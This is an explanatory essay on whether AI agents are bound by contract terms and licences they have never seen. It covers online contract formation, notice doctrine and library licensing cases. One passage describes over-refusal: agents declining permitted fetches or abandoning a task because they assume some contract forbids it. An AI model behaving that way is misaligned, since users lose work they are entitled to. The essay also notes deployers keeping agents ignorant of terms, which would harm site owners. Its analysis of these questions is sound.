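# Should AI Agents Obey Contracts They Have Never Seen?

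## What the agent sees and what the contract says

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing and downloading, to complete a task. The person who gives it the task is its *user*. The company or institution that runs it and sets its instructions and tools is its *deployer*. Most of what an agent fetches belongs to someone else, and the owner has often attached conditions by contract. An *unseen restriction* is a limit on conduct that comes from an agreement the agent has not been shown. People disagree about which of these limits an agent should infer and honour, but until recently the answer mattered little. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) dates the change to late 2025, when agents began to manage online tasks they previously could not.

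Suppose a student asks an AI agent, run by an AI company, to collect every article on one drug from a database her university subscribes to. The publisher's licence with the university bans bulk downloading, but neither the student nor the agent has ever seen it. The agent sees that the login works and that, after 200 downloads, the database refuses a request.

A similar case occurred at the University of British Columbia. UBC Library, in *Factiva* (2025), told users of a news database that the library's licence allowed 100 articles per session and that the vendor had reported several sessions of more than 10,000. From 23 October 2025 the vendor let users download only one article at a time, and the library announced a fix on 18 December. It did not report whether a person, a script or an AI agent was responsible for the large sessions. Kyoto University Library Network, in *Electronic Journal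 “Excessive Access” Recent Case* (2018), warned researchers to expect terse messages such as "excessive use" or "access stopped", and said that publishers do not disclose their thresholds.

A current example of the contract behind such a refusal is the *Elsevier Subscription Agreement* (2026) between the publisher Elsevier and Maynooth University, which signed for a group of Irish institutions. Students and staff may download "a reasonable portion of individual items", with no number specified. They may not use robots, crawlers or other automated downloading programs. They also may not combine the articles with an AI tool unless the tool runs in a closed environment for the university or the user alone, trains no outside company's algorithm and passes nothing to a third party. A separate clause lets them store the publisher's full dataset on a secure server and mine it for non-commercial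 research, again without robots, and the limits on mining do not apply to open-access articles. So the licence might well permit the student's project but forbid her method, which an agent would be unlikely to work out from a refusal at article 201.

An agent that knew the terms of one licence also could not assume that they applied to another. The earlier *Elsevier Subscription Agreement* (2023) with the University of California San Diego, which covers the medical database Embase, bans only robots that "continuously and automatically" search or scrape, and its list of restrictions does not mention AI.

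### The legal vocabulary

A *contract* is an agreement that courts will enforce. If a student offers €20 for a used textbook and the owner accepts, the student owes the money and the owner owes the book. A contract requires *assent*, meaning words or conduct by which a person agrees to the terms, such as a signature or a nod at an auction. A *licence* is permission to use something on stated conditions, as when a photographer lets a magazine print a picture once. The university's deal with the publisher is a contract that includes a licence.

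People seldom sign anything online, so whether terms bind them depends largely on how they came across those terms. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) describes the usual forms. With *clickwrap*, the visitor clicks a box or button that reads "I agree" before going further. With *browsewrap*, the terms sit behind a link, usually at the foot of the page, and the site owner claims that they bind anyone who uses the site, even someone who reads a single recipe and leaves.

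Whether a court accepts that theory depends largely on notice. A person has *actual notice* when someone has told her of the terms or she has received them, for instance in an email. She has *inquiry notice* when she knows enough that a reasonably careful person would look for the terms. A plain sentence above the sign-up button, with a visible link, would often be enough. Judges closely examine the design of the screen. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, a federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that the sign-up and chat screens of xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. The company therefore could not rely on a clause in them to move a user's privacy suit to Texas.

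*Privity* is the rule that only the parties to a contract can be bound by it or, traditionally, enforce it. If a tenant promises her landlord that nobody will smoke in the flat and a guest then smokes there, the landlord has a contract claim against the tenant but not against the guest.

Websites also address software directly. In a *robots.txt* file, a website states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. A newspaper might use one to ask OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay out of its archive. The file does not block crawlers, and Atkinson describes following it as voluntary. A *technical barrier* is anything in the system that refuses or limits access, such as a login page or the one-article cap at the University of British Columbia.

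### Four distances from the contract

Unseen restrictions differ in who could have supplied the text to the agent and how much effort that would have taken.

The closest terms are those that the user accepted but did not pass on to the agent. The student once opened an account with an online shop, clicked "I agree", and now sends an agent in with her password. She may have agreed to the sort of clause that Pattison and colleagues list, such as "no bots", "no credential sharing" or no automated access, with examples from Amazon, LinkedIn, eBay and the New York Times. She could have told the agent about the clause if she had read it. She plainly did assent, but it is uncertain whether she may delegate to a machine what she may do herself. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls this conflict the "delegation gap".

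Terms that a site has posted but nobody in the chain has opened are further from the agent's view. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gathered the terms and robots.txt files of 1,895 heavily visited websites and classed 1,626 of them as explicitly prohibiting scraping, the automated collection of content. Of those, 1,024 prohibit it in their terms but have no matching block in robots.txt, so an agent that checked only robots.txt would miss 63% of the bans. The study dropped sites with conditional rules, so the real web is less clear-cut than these figures suggest. Still, the terms are public, and an agent could usually check them with one or two fetches.

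The agent's deployer may also have its own contract with a supplier. An AI company might buy search results on condition that it does not store them, then run an agent that has no information about the condition. The student's case would be similar if the university ran the agent on a campus platform, because the publisher's licence would then be the deployer's own contract. Staff who hold the licence could put the download limit into the agent's instructions, but they may not have thought to do so. The University of Arizona Libraries warn students that a campus licence for an AI tool such as Gemini does not give them permission to upload library articles to it, because separate agreements cover the tool and the articles.

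The terms farthest from the agent are those between two strangers, which no outsider can read. For example, a picture agency lets a newspaper show a photograph for a month, and a reader's agent finds it still on the newspaper's page in week six. The page doesn't show the deadline. The student's case also belongs in this group if an AI company is the deployer, since neither the company nor the agent has any link to the university's deal with the publisher.

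This is a mild case, though. The two Elsevier agreements are on the open web, and their confidentiality clauses cover the financial terms and commercial conditions, not the rules on use. In its *Electronic Resources Use Policy*, UC Davis Library invites users to email for the detailed terms of a particular resource. The Arizona librarians give the same advice, explaining that they sign thousands of agreements a year, all different, and that students cannot simply look up the terms. So the student can ask someone who knows the terms, and the agent can either suggest that she do so or guess what they are.

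### Two senses of "agent"

In computing, an agent is software that acts, while in law it is someone who acts for another person, the *principal*, and can change that person's legal position. For example, an estate agent with the right authority can commit a client to a sale. Pattison and colleagues note that agency law imposes duties of loyalty, care and obedience on the agent and determines when the agent has exceeded its authority. An AI agent is not by itself an agent in this legal sense. It has no money to pay damages, and nobody can sue it.

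That leaves open who is acting when the software visits a website. An American appeals court addressed the question on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The opinion, by Judge Smith (2026), lifted an order keeping the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI company, off Amazon's site. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that when a customer gives the agent a task on Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The decision came at a preliminary stage and concerned statutes against computer intrusion. It bears on who made the visit, but contract law determines whether Amazon's terms of use bind that visitor.

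### Being bound, being liable, and having reason to comply

People who argue about cases like the student's often confuse three questions: whether the contract legally binds anyone involved, who is liable for the damage, and what the agent should do. Answering one may not settle the others.

Librarians give conflicting accounts of who is bound by a licence. In *Licensee Obligations*, a chapter of a handbook on library licences, Zimmerman, Limpitlaw and Samberg write that a library's users are not parties to the contract and "are not directly obligated to obey the contract terms". If a student breaks them, the publisher's contract claim is against the library. The Arizona librarians, however, tell students that anyone who logs in "must comply with the terms of the license agreement". University rules partly reconcile the two accounts. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that universities have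 codes of conduct and library policies, which a student can be obliged to obey without owing the publisher anything under the licence. The Irish agreement adds to the confusion by listing what "the Subscriber and its Authorized Users" may not do, as though the users had signed, but naming them in the contract does not make them parties to it.

Under the Irish agreement, the university is liable for a student's unauthorised use only if its own negligence or wilful misconduct led to the use, or if it let the use continue after actual notice. A student could therefore break the download rule without anyone owing the publisher damages for breach of contract. But if her copying infringes copyright, Zimmerman and colleagues note, the publisher may have a claim against her directly, whether or not the contract binds her.

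Some of the harm falls on people who are neither bound nor liable. The Irish agreement lets Elsevier suspend access from wherever the misuse occurred. Nobre (2025), in *Unfair licensing practices*, reports a licensing manager's account of publishers cutting off an entire campus over one user's alleged misuse. UC Davis Library now lists AI agents, along with robots and spiders, among the automated tools that can trigger such a block. Publishers are also pressing libraries to accept wider liability for what users do. Finland's library consortium and the American Chemical Society failed to reach an agreement for 2025 because they could not settle that point.

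The other two questions do not settle what the agent should do. An agent might have good reason to stop at article 200 even if no contract binds the student, because continuing could make a colleague lose access to the database the day before a deadline. It might also doubt that a binding clause deserves obedience. For example, Nobre quotes a licence that prohibits any browser with a connected AI function, which would rule out software that many readers use without thinking about it.

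An agent can also be too cautious. *Over-refusal* means declining an action that no restriction forbids. Imperial and colleagues count it whenever an agent declines to fetch pages from one of the 269 sites in their sample that do not prohibit scraping. A student is also worse off if their agent gives up at the first article because it assumes some contract probably forbids access.

### Five views

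Five views compete to say how an agent should treat terms it has never seen.

- Terms that nobody accepted bind nobody, so an agent need not go looking for limits to which neither its user nor its deployer agreed.
- Notice of the terms is enough: anyone who knows of them, or has good reason to look for them, accepts them by carrying on.
- A contract stops at its parties, and outsiders need heed only the other laws, such as copyright, that protect the same material against everyone.
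- The agent may do whatever its user may do, because it is only the means by which she exercises a right she already has.
- Agents should respect some restrictions that no court would enforce against them or their users, because ignoring those restrictions can wrong or harm other people.

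## The view that terms nobody accepted bind nobody

People take on contractual duties by agreeing to them, whereas other duties, such as a driver's duty not to run over a stranger, apply whether or not anyone agrees. The legal philosopher Charles Fried built *Contract as Promise* (1981) on this idea, arguing that people create new obligations for themselves by promising. It follows that nobody can create a contractual duty for someone else merely by writing it down. If a café owner tapes a note under the counter charging every visitor €5 for the view, her customers don't owe her the €5.

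Under this view, people who accept terms without reading them are still bound. Someone who signs a lease without reading it still owes the rent. Courts judge acceptance by asking whether a person knew, or had reason to know, that the other side would take her conduct as agreement. A click on "I agree" meets that standard even if she skipped the text. In *Court Upholds Instagram's TOS*, the law professor Goldman describes a suit in which an organisation told the court that it had not read Instagram's terms, and the court upheld them anyway. The view does excuse people whose use of a website never amounted to acceptance, and American courts have spent more than twenty years working out how to distinguish such use from acceptance.

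### What the visitor could see

In the leading case, Netscape, which made an early web browser, invited visitors to download a free add-on called SmartDownload. The request to review and agree to the licence appeared below the "Download" button, and visitors had to scroll down to see it. Several users sued, alleging that the add-on secretly reported which files they downloaded. Netscape replied that the licence required all such disputes to go to *arbitration*, a private hearing that replaces a court case.

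In *Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp* (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, asked whether a reasonably prudent user would have known about the licence before clicking "Download". Netscape argued that the scroll bar showed there was more of the page to read. The judges answered that users had no reason to think the rest of the page contained a contract, and held that clicking the button did not signify agreement to one. Netscape clearly knew how to obtain agreement, because its browser's installer displayed a licence and stopped unless the user clicked "Yes".

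Christopher Specht, after whom the case is named, had never downloaded the add-on. He ran a website that offered files, and Netscape argued that he benefited from the licence because the program helped his visitors download them. The court found that benefit too speculative to bind him.

In August 2011 Kevin Nguyen ordered two heavily discounted tablets from Barnes & Noble's website, and the bookseller cancelled the order the next day. He sued, and the company invoked an arbitration clause in its terms of use. A "Terms of Use" link appeared in the bottom left corner of every page, and at checkout it was underlined, green and close to the button he had to press. Nguyen did not open the terms, which said that visiting the site counted as accepting them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him.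 It held that even a conspicuous link near the right button is not enough to bind a user if the site gives no other notice and asks for no act of agreement.

The company also pointed out that Nguyen was familiar with such terms, since he used other sites that had them and his own personal website did too. The court thought this irrelevant to whether he had notice of Barnes & Noble's terms. An AI agent may well have learned in training that websites often ban scraping and publishers often ban bulk downloading, but by the court's reasoning, that general knowledge would not give it notice of a particular contract.

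The third case involved websites that offered gift cards and free samples in exchange for contact details. Stephanie Hernandez saw a cheerful greeting, a box with her postcode and a large green button to continue. The sentence "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions which includes mandatory arbitration" appeared in tiny grey type between the box and the button. Erica Russell saw the same sentence on her phone. Both later sued over unwanted marketing calls and texts.

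In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found two defects in a website's notice of its terms. The notice was barely legible, with links that did not look like links, and nothing on the page told users that pressing the button meant agreeing. The court suggested wording that would have fixed the second defect: "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree to the Terms & Conditions."

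*Berman* also set out the test that courts in California now use. Unless the website's operator can prove that a visitor actually knew of the agreement, a contract exists only if:

1. the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and
2. the visitor then does something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows assent to them.

### How strictly courts apply the test

In January 2020, Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms. The company stopped charging her when the gyms closed in the pandemic, then started again when they reopened, and she sued. ClassPass had mentioned its terms on three sign-up screens. On one, the notice began "By signing up you agree", but the button was labelled "Continue". On the last, a statement of agreement to the terms appeared above a button labelled "Redeem now".

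The majority in the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025) held that the first of ClassPass's three screens did not give conspicuous notice of the terms and that, even if the other two did, Chabolla had not unambiguously agreed to the terms on either. Fenwick's *That's a Wrap*, a law firm analysis, attributes the result to small grey type outside the user's natural path through the page, and to wording that did not match the buttons. Judge Bybee dissented, finding three conspicuous notices and three acts of agreement. No judge on the panel doubted that a contract requires assent, so the case supports that principle more firmly than any particular standard for web design. Seven weeks later, the court ruled the same way against another company, and one of its judges urged it to revisit its precedents, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online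 User Agreements*.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, was also strict. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) reports that the court refused to enforce terms that the subscription service Zeus had linked in small grey text below two large red buttons.

xAI's sign-up terms failed in court twice in 2026. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, the August ruling in a privacy suit over Grok, the judge read the sign-up page from the top, as a new user would. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes four sign-up buttons, then the line "Already have an account? Sign in", then empty space, then a grey sentence about the terms. The judge reasoned that a new user would stop at the sign-in line, which was meant for people who already had an account. The chat screen had a notice that sending a message meant agreeing to the terms,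 but it was at the foot of the page, and the typing box was in the top third.

*Skaggs* supports the view more strongly than most of these cases because the judge thought the plaintiff should have expected some terms. Goldman explains in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that the plaintiff had opened an account when he did not need one and had used it repeatedly to ask about his health and finances. A reasonable person in that relationship would expect terms, but he had not accepted them because the company had not shown them to him clearly enough.

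*Rose v. SpaceXAI*, decided on 22 October, followed the same reasoning. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had tricked them into subscriptions that renewed automatically, and the judge refused to send them to arbitration. In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, Goldman (2026) quotes the judge's observation that xAI let people open accounts without checking that they knew about the terms. A week earlier, though, a New York court had enforced the terms of X, the affiliated social network, against a user who had signed up on a screen with a blue, underlined link to them and later clicked "Got It" on a pop-up about new terms. Goldman doubts that "Got It" means "I accept". A company that wants certainty can require users to tick a box, which xAI chose not to do.

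### Terms that stop at the login

Nearly all of these plaintiffs were consumers who had downloaded a program, bought something or signed up for a service. *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), decided by a federal trial court in California, involved conduct closer to what AI agents do. Bright Data sells data that it collects automatically from websites. It had held accounts on Facebook and Instagram, so it had accepted Meta's terms, which prohibited automated collection without permission. Meta sued for breach of contract.

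Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data on that claim. He read the terms as governing account holders' use of the services, and found no evidence that Bright Data had collected anything from behind the login. When it collected public pages while logged out, it was in the same position as a visitor who had never opened an account.

Nguyen and Chabolla were not bound because they had accepted nothing, whereas Bright Data had accepted a contract that did not cover the conduct in question. The Bright Data ruling suggests that a user's acceptance may not cover everything her AI agent does. If she has agreed to a shop's ban on bots, the ban plausibly applies when her agent signs in with her password, but it may not apply when the agent reads the shop's public pages without signing in. The shop could rewrite the clause to cover logged-out visits, but it would still have to prove that a visitor with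 no account had accepted it. Copyright law may also limit such clauses.

### The charge of pseudo-contract

Some scholars think that courts are still far too generous to website owners. In *Pseudo-Contract and Shared Meaning Analysis* (2019), Robin Kar and Margaret Jane Radin criticised how courts treat *boilerplate*, the standard text that one side drafts and the other cannot negotiate. They argue that people making an agreement rely on each other to communicate cooperatively, by mentioning what matters and leaving out what does not. If a man selling a bicycle hands over forty pages of terms as the buyer rides off, few people would think that the buyer had agreed to every term in them. On this account, courts gradually stopped asking what the parties had agreed and began asking whether one of them had made a text available. Kar and Radin call much of what courts now enforce *pseudo-contract*,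 text that looks like an agreement but does not record one.

In 2025, Kar and Xiaowei Yu extended the argument to privacy terms. Pasquale and Carter (2025) endorse it in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*. Under the test they describe, which would replace the current one, a court would ask whether the disputed text "was communicated in a sufficiently cooperative manner to produce a common meaning". Many clickwrap terms would fail this test, including terms that *Berman* would uphold. A website could still bind visitors to a few short conditions that they could realistically take in.

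The evidence on reading supports the critics. Pasquale and Carter cite research suggesting that only 0.2 percent of software buyers open the licence for at least a second, and an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take about forty minutes a day. But the critique is a proposal for reform, and courts still routinely enforce clickwrap. A short, plain condition also does not necessarily become a pseudo-contract because it sits in a long document. A ban on automated downloading, for example, is easy to understand, and a site could easily state it on its own.

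AI agents could weaken the premise that nobody reads terms. Pasquale and Carter expect "automated consumer agents" that interview a user about her preferences, read the terms she encounters and reject those she would dislike. They think people will want such help even if terms become short, because most people will not read short terms either. They also worry that companies that want users' data will distribute their own lenient agents.

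The agent in that picture is there to refuse terms, but it could also accept them. Pasquale and Carter note that American statutes on electronic transactions already allow software to form a contract, even if no person reviewed what it did, and that the user may still be bound when her agent makes a mistake. So an agent that clicks "I agree" to get past a pop-up may have accepted the terms on her behalf. The defence that nobody accepted the terms works only if the software did not accept them either, and a user whose agent clicks through every box would soon lose it.

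### From shoppers to machines

In the consumer cases, the companies invoked their terms defensively, to move a dispute to arbitration or a distant court. They did not accuse their customers of doing anything the terms prohibited. Judges may well feel more sympathy for a shopper who would lose the chance to have her case heard in court than for a company that has copied a million pages.

The legal rule concerns whether a contract exists, regardless of its terms. In *Berman*, the companies stressed that their notice had specifically mentioned arbitration. The Ninth Circuit said this made no difference because the visitors had not assented to any of the terms. If there is no contract, neither an arbitration clause nor a ban on robots is binding as a contract term.

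Who runs the machine matters more. The court in *Nguyen* described a reluctance to enforce browsewrap "against individual consumers", and cited a 2006 survey by the law professor Mark Lemley, who found that courts had enforced such terms against corporations but not against individuals. An AI company that collects data for its own purposes therefore has less protection. A student whose agent fetches articles for her coursework has a better claim to a consumer's protection, at least if the law treats her as the visitor. The appeals court treated the user as the visitor in its August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent, although it was interpreting statutes on computer intrusion.

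The test's requirement of conspicuous notice also assumes a human reader. The judges in these cases worried about grey type, empty space and a colourful logo that drew the eye away. They had in mind an ordinary internet user, and in *Berman* they expressly declined to base the standard on what an expert would notice. An agent that works from a page's underlying text can read a grey footer as easily as a headline, though one that works from screenshots may be more like a person. If a court asked what a reasonably careful machine would notice, it might find almost every posted link conspicuous.

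That would leave the requirement of assent, which applies whether or not the visitor can see. Fetching a page counts as agreement only if the visitor has reason to know that the site will treat it that way. Many sites explain this only in the terms themselves, so an agent would have to visit the site to learn that visiting counts as acceptance. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, considered a similar problem in *Trimble v. Entrata* in August 2026. Goldman reports that a rent-payment site claimed the right to change its terms at will and to bind tenants to the new version whenever they visited. A tenant could not check for changes without accepting them, and the majority held that the company's promise to arbitrate was illusory.

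The exception for actual knowledge is the most awkward part of the case law for this view. The Ninth Circuit said the result might have been different if Nguyen had known of the terms, and courts have often enforced browsewrap against people who knew of the terms, as in *Register.com v. Verio*. A deployer could therefore build agents that never open a terms page. Since most of the scraping bans that Imperial and colleagues found had no matching block in robots.txt, such an agent would not learn of many of them, and its deployer would benefit from that ignorance.

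Defenders of the view have two replies. One is that website owners control their pages and could ask for a click. That is persuasive for a shop's checkout but less so for a newspaper, which would annoy every reader to bind a few machines. The other reply is moral. Knowing what someone wants is not the same as promising to do it, so the café's customers would owe nothing even if one of them found the note under the counter. On this argument, courts go too far when they treat knowing the terms and continuing to use the site as consent. The position is coherent, but the case law does not fully support it.

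### The student's downloads

The publisher's licence is an easier case for this view than a website's terms, because the publisher never offered it to the student. Neither she nor her agent signed anything or clicked on anything that mentioned it. The university accepted the licence and must keep to it, but on this view its acceptance does not bind her.

A publisher might reply that she benefits from the licence every time she logs in. American courts do sometimes hold an outsider to an arbitration clause if she "knowingly exploits" a contract and benefits from it directly. Her access to the articles comes much more directly from the university's contract than Specht's supposed commissions did from Netscape's. But it is hard to knowingly exploit a contract whose terms you have never seen. The doctrine, as the court described it in *Nguyen*, also concerns the duty to arbitrate, and extending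 it to a limit on downloads would be a considerable step.

The refusal after 200 articles does not change the answer either. It may lead the agent to suspect that a contract exists, but the user in *Skaggs* had reason to expect terms and was still not bound by them. The message contains no conditions and no notice that another request would count as accepting them. On this view, the student has no contractual duty to stop at 200, and her agent need not search for the licence or guess at its contents. The answer would change if she had ticked a box accepting the library's rules when she first logged in, or if the university were running the agent, because then someone responsible for the downloads would have agreed to a limit. Even on the original facts, she has no right to article 201, because the publisher never promised to supply her with articles.

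## The view that notice of the terms is enough

Someone who orders a coffee after reading the price on the board owes that price, even if she never said she would pay it, because she knew the terms and could have left. People who think notice is enough apply the same reasoning to websites. An owner may let visitors in on conditions, and a visitor who knows the conditions and comes in has accepted them, even if she privately objects. So has a visitor who had good reason to look for conditions and chose not to, since otherwise people could avoid any condition by not reading it.

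This view still requires assent, but its supporters hold that someone who knows of the terms and carries on has accepted them. Those who say that unaccepted terms bind nobody dispute that this counts as acceptance.

### The apple stand

The leading American case is Register.com v. Verio. Register.com sold domain names under a contract with ICANN, the non-profit body that administers them. The contract required it to give the public free access to the contact details of everyone who registered a name, through a database called WHOIS. Verio, which sold web design and related services, wrote a robot that queried the database every day for new registrants, and its staff then approached them by email, post and telephone. Register.com sold similar services and objected. Each reply to the robot carried a notice that began "By submitting a WHOIS query, you agree" and prohibited mass email. Register.com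 later extended the ban to post and telephone. Verio stopped the emails but continued the letters and calls, and Register.com sued in August 2000.

In *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004), Verio argued that it had never agreed to Register.com's terms because the notice always arrived after the data. Judge Leval, writing for the Second Circuit, accepted that this might well have excused a single query or a few sporadic ones. But Verio sent numerous queries a day, received the notice each time and admitted that it knew the terms. Leval compared Verio to a visitor at a roadside fruit stand who bites into an apple and sees a sign pricing apples at 50 cents only as he turns to leave. The visitor may owe nothing for that apple. But if he comes back several times a day and eats another each time, he can no longer plead that the sign is badly placed.

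Verio also argued that it had read the terms and rejected them. Leval answered that Verio could either take the data on those terms or not take it. He thought a click on "I agree" was essential in many circumstances, but not when someone who takes a benefit already knows the conditions. He distinguished *Specht* on this basis, because Netscape's users had visited once to download a program and nothing showed that they had seen the licence.

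The ruling is weaker than its fame suggests, because it upheld a preliminary order and so decided only that Register.com was likely to win on the contract. The judges also disagreed. Judge Fred Parker, who was assigned to draft an opinion for Register.com, changed his mind while writing it and died before the decision came out. His colleagues printed his draft as an appendix. Parker agreed that repeated exposure had given Verio notice of the terms, but he did not think this created a contract. Register.com handed over the data before stating its terms, did not own the data, and had promised ICANN not to add restrictions like the ban on post and telephone marketing. In his view, Verio could therefore keep taking the data while rejecting the extra terms. The majority replied that Register.com owed that promise to ICANN alone, and that Verio should have complained to ICANN.

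Parker's draft shows that the apple story assumes the stallholder owns the apples. If he had contracted with the village to give them away, a sign demanding 50 cents would look like a bluff, and a villager who ignored it every morning would not obviously be agreeing to anything. Knowledge of a demand is good evidence of acceptance when the person making it could have withheld the goods, but much weaker evidence when he had no right to charge for them.

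Eric Goldman has a different objection. In *Cairo v. Crossmedia Services*, a post on his blog, he argues that the Register.com decision improperly conflates contract with *quasi-contract*, a duty to pay for a benefit that it would be unjust to keep for nothing. Quasi-contract needs no agreement. Several of the authorities that Leval cited do concern people who accepted services knowing that the provider expected payment. Under those authorities, the visitor would owe a fair price for his apples, but it would be harder to hold him to a line on the sign that prohibited baking them in pies. Most of the restrictions that an AI agent meets are closer to the ban on pies than to a demand for payment.

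### From knowing to having reason to know

Cairo ran a search site for sales at local shops. Its crawler collected offers from retailers' online circulars, many of them hosted by CrossMedia. Nearly every CrossMedia page carried a notice that anyone who continued was agreeing to its terms of use, which banned robots and required disputes to be resolved in Chicago. The crawler could not read the terms or report that they existed. Verio had admitted knowing the terms in its case, but Cairo told the court that nobody at the company knew of CrossMedia's until just before CrossMedia sent a warning letter on 1 November 2004. CrossMedia alleged that the crawling then continued, at many thousands of visits a month. Cairo sued in California for a declaration that it had done nothing wrong.

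In *Cairo, Inc. v. Crossmedia Services, Inc.* (2005), Judge James Ware of the Northern District of California dismissed Cairo's suit because Crossmedia's terms did not allow it to proceed in California. He reasoned that Cairo, like Verio, accepted the terms by continuing to visit the pages once it knew of them. He added that Cairo's "repeated and automated use" of the pages could justify treating it as having known of the terms even earlier.

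That addition takes the law much further, and Ware supported it only by citing the Register.com case, where knowledge was not in dispute. It makes some sense, since a person who passed the same notice thousands of times a month would surely have read it. But Ware limited his findings to where the suit should be heard, and the court marked the order "not for citation". Another California court had been more careful in March 2003, in Ticketmaster's suit against the rival site Tickets.com. According to WilmerHale's *Can Website Terms and Conditions Create a Binding Online Contract*, the judge ruled that a trial would have to settle whether Tickets.com knew, or should have known, of conditions announced on Ticketmaster's home page.

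LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ offers little support for holding visitors to terms they know of but have never accepted. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles automatically and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. Pattison and colleagues cite the case as legal backing for platforms that ban automated access in their terms. In the Northern District of California's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), Judge Chen, who later decided the Bright Data case, did find that the scraping breached LinkedIn's User Agreement. hiQ had known of the ban since at least 2015, when its chief executive received the relevant passage by email, but it had also accepted the agreement when it bought advertising and signed up for subscriptions.

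It does show that a website owner's knowledge of scraping can count against the owner too. LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences for years, spoken at them and accepted awards. LinkedIn may have known about the scraping as early as October 2014, yet it sent no legal demand until May 2017. Chen held that a jury could find that LinkedIn had given up its right to enforce the ban against hiQ, or had led hiQ to rely on its tolerance, so he refused to give judgment on the scraping without a trial. A month later the two companies settled in a *Stip. & Prop. Consent Judgment & Permanent Injunction* (2022), which entered judgment against hiQ for $500,000 but, being by consent, set no precedent. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) recounts that hiQ had fared better on the separate issue of unauthorised access to computers.

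### Businesses and everyone else

Lemley's 2006 survey found that courts had enforced browsewrap almost only against businesses. If notice were enough, it should not matter who receives it. Lemley explained that courts presume a business knows what it is doing when it visits another company's site. He also saw a problem with this presumption. Because a company's employees act for it, a large firm might be "agreeing" to hundreds of contracts a day, with terms that nobody reads and that contradict one another. A firm with a few thousand AI agents at work would reach that number within hours.

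Later rulings mostly fit the pattern. *Online agreement to arbitrate not enforceable*, on the lawyer Evan Brown's blog Internet Cases, describes several. In 2019 a federal court in Ohio enforced a music site's posted terms against a business that had used the site's recordings in advertisements. In 2024, courts in California and Washington refused to hold customers of Urban Outfitters and of a casino-game company to arbitration clauses. A New Jersey court did bind a consumer in 2019, a woman injured on a tour she had booked online, but a sentence directly under the "Book Now" button had told her that clicking meant agreeing to the terms. These cases are one lawyer's selection, not a new count of rulings, so they cannot show how strong the pattern still is.

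The most useful of these cases for AI companies is *DHI Group v. Kent* (2017). Oilpro accused a competitor, DHI, of scraping its site in breach of its browsewrap terms, and DHI replied that it had never agreed to them. The Texas court let the claim go ahead, partly because DHI had a similar site with similar terms and could plausibly be expected to know that Oilpro had them. The Ninth Circuit had rejected the same argument against Kevin Nguyen, whose personal website also had terms, but the Texas judge limited the reasoning to sophisticated businesses that use browsewrap themselves. An AI company that bans bots from its own pages would therefore have trouble avoiding this reasoning, but it would not apply to a student with no website.

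This suggests that Lemley's pattern is compatible with the notice view. Businesses are much more likely to know what they will find at the foot of a page, and that knowledge, rather than their status as businesses, may be what binds them.

### Atkinson's argument about bots

Atkinson takes the view furthest for software. He argues that a bot is a tool, like a hammer in a builder's hand, because a legal agent must consent to act for someone and a bot cannot consent to anything. Anything a bot does on a site is therefore its deployer's act. He adds that if bots did count as legal agents, their acts would bind the deployer anyway.

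The hiQ ruling supports that last point. hiQ hired contractors to check identities on LinkedIn and advised them to open fake accounts, then argued that it was not responsible for what independent contractors did. Chen held that they were hiQ's agents for the purpose of logging in, because hiQ kept a high degree of control over how they did so, and he gave LinkedIn judgment on that part of its claim. A company that writes an AI agent's instructions has at least as much control over the agent, and it should not expect to escape liability by using software instead of contractors.

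It is harder to show from the bot's acts that the deployer knew of the terms. Atkinson observes that scraping bots usually copy every page of a site, including the one with the terms. He argues that the deployer then has actual notice, so the size and colour of the link to the terms no longer matter. He expects the objection that bots do not understand what they copy, and replies that people can be bound by terms they do not understand.

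That is true of a person who clicks "I agree" to a text she could not follow, but she at least knows that she is agreeing to something. A company that has copied billions of pages may not know that one of them bans scraping on a particular site. Agency law sometimes treats one person's knowledge as another's. Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, a principal has notice of what her agent knows or has reason to know, if it is material to the agent's duties. There are exceptions for an agent who acts against the principal and for one who owes somebody else a duty of secrecy. If a restaurant sends a kitchen hand to the apple stand and he reads the sign, the restaurant cannot claim that it didn't know the price. But the rule applies to agents, and Atkinson has just argued that bots are not agents. If a bot is a tool, like a hammer, it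 has no knowledge that a court could attribute to its user.

He could still argue that the deployer has *received* the terms, as a firm receives a letter it leaves unopened. The comparison is only partly fair, because the sender addresses a letter to someone, whereas a scraper picks up a terms page along with everything else. *Cairo* does not quite support him either. Cairo's crawler had visited pages carrying a notice thousands of times, yet Ware dated the company's actual knowledge from when its staff learned of the terms, and relied on imputed knowledge for the earlier period.

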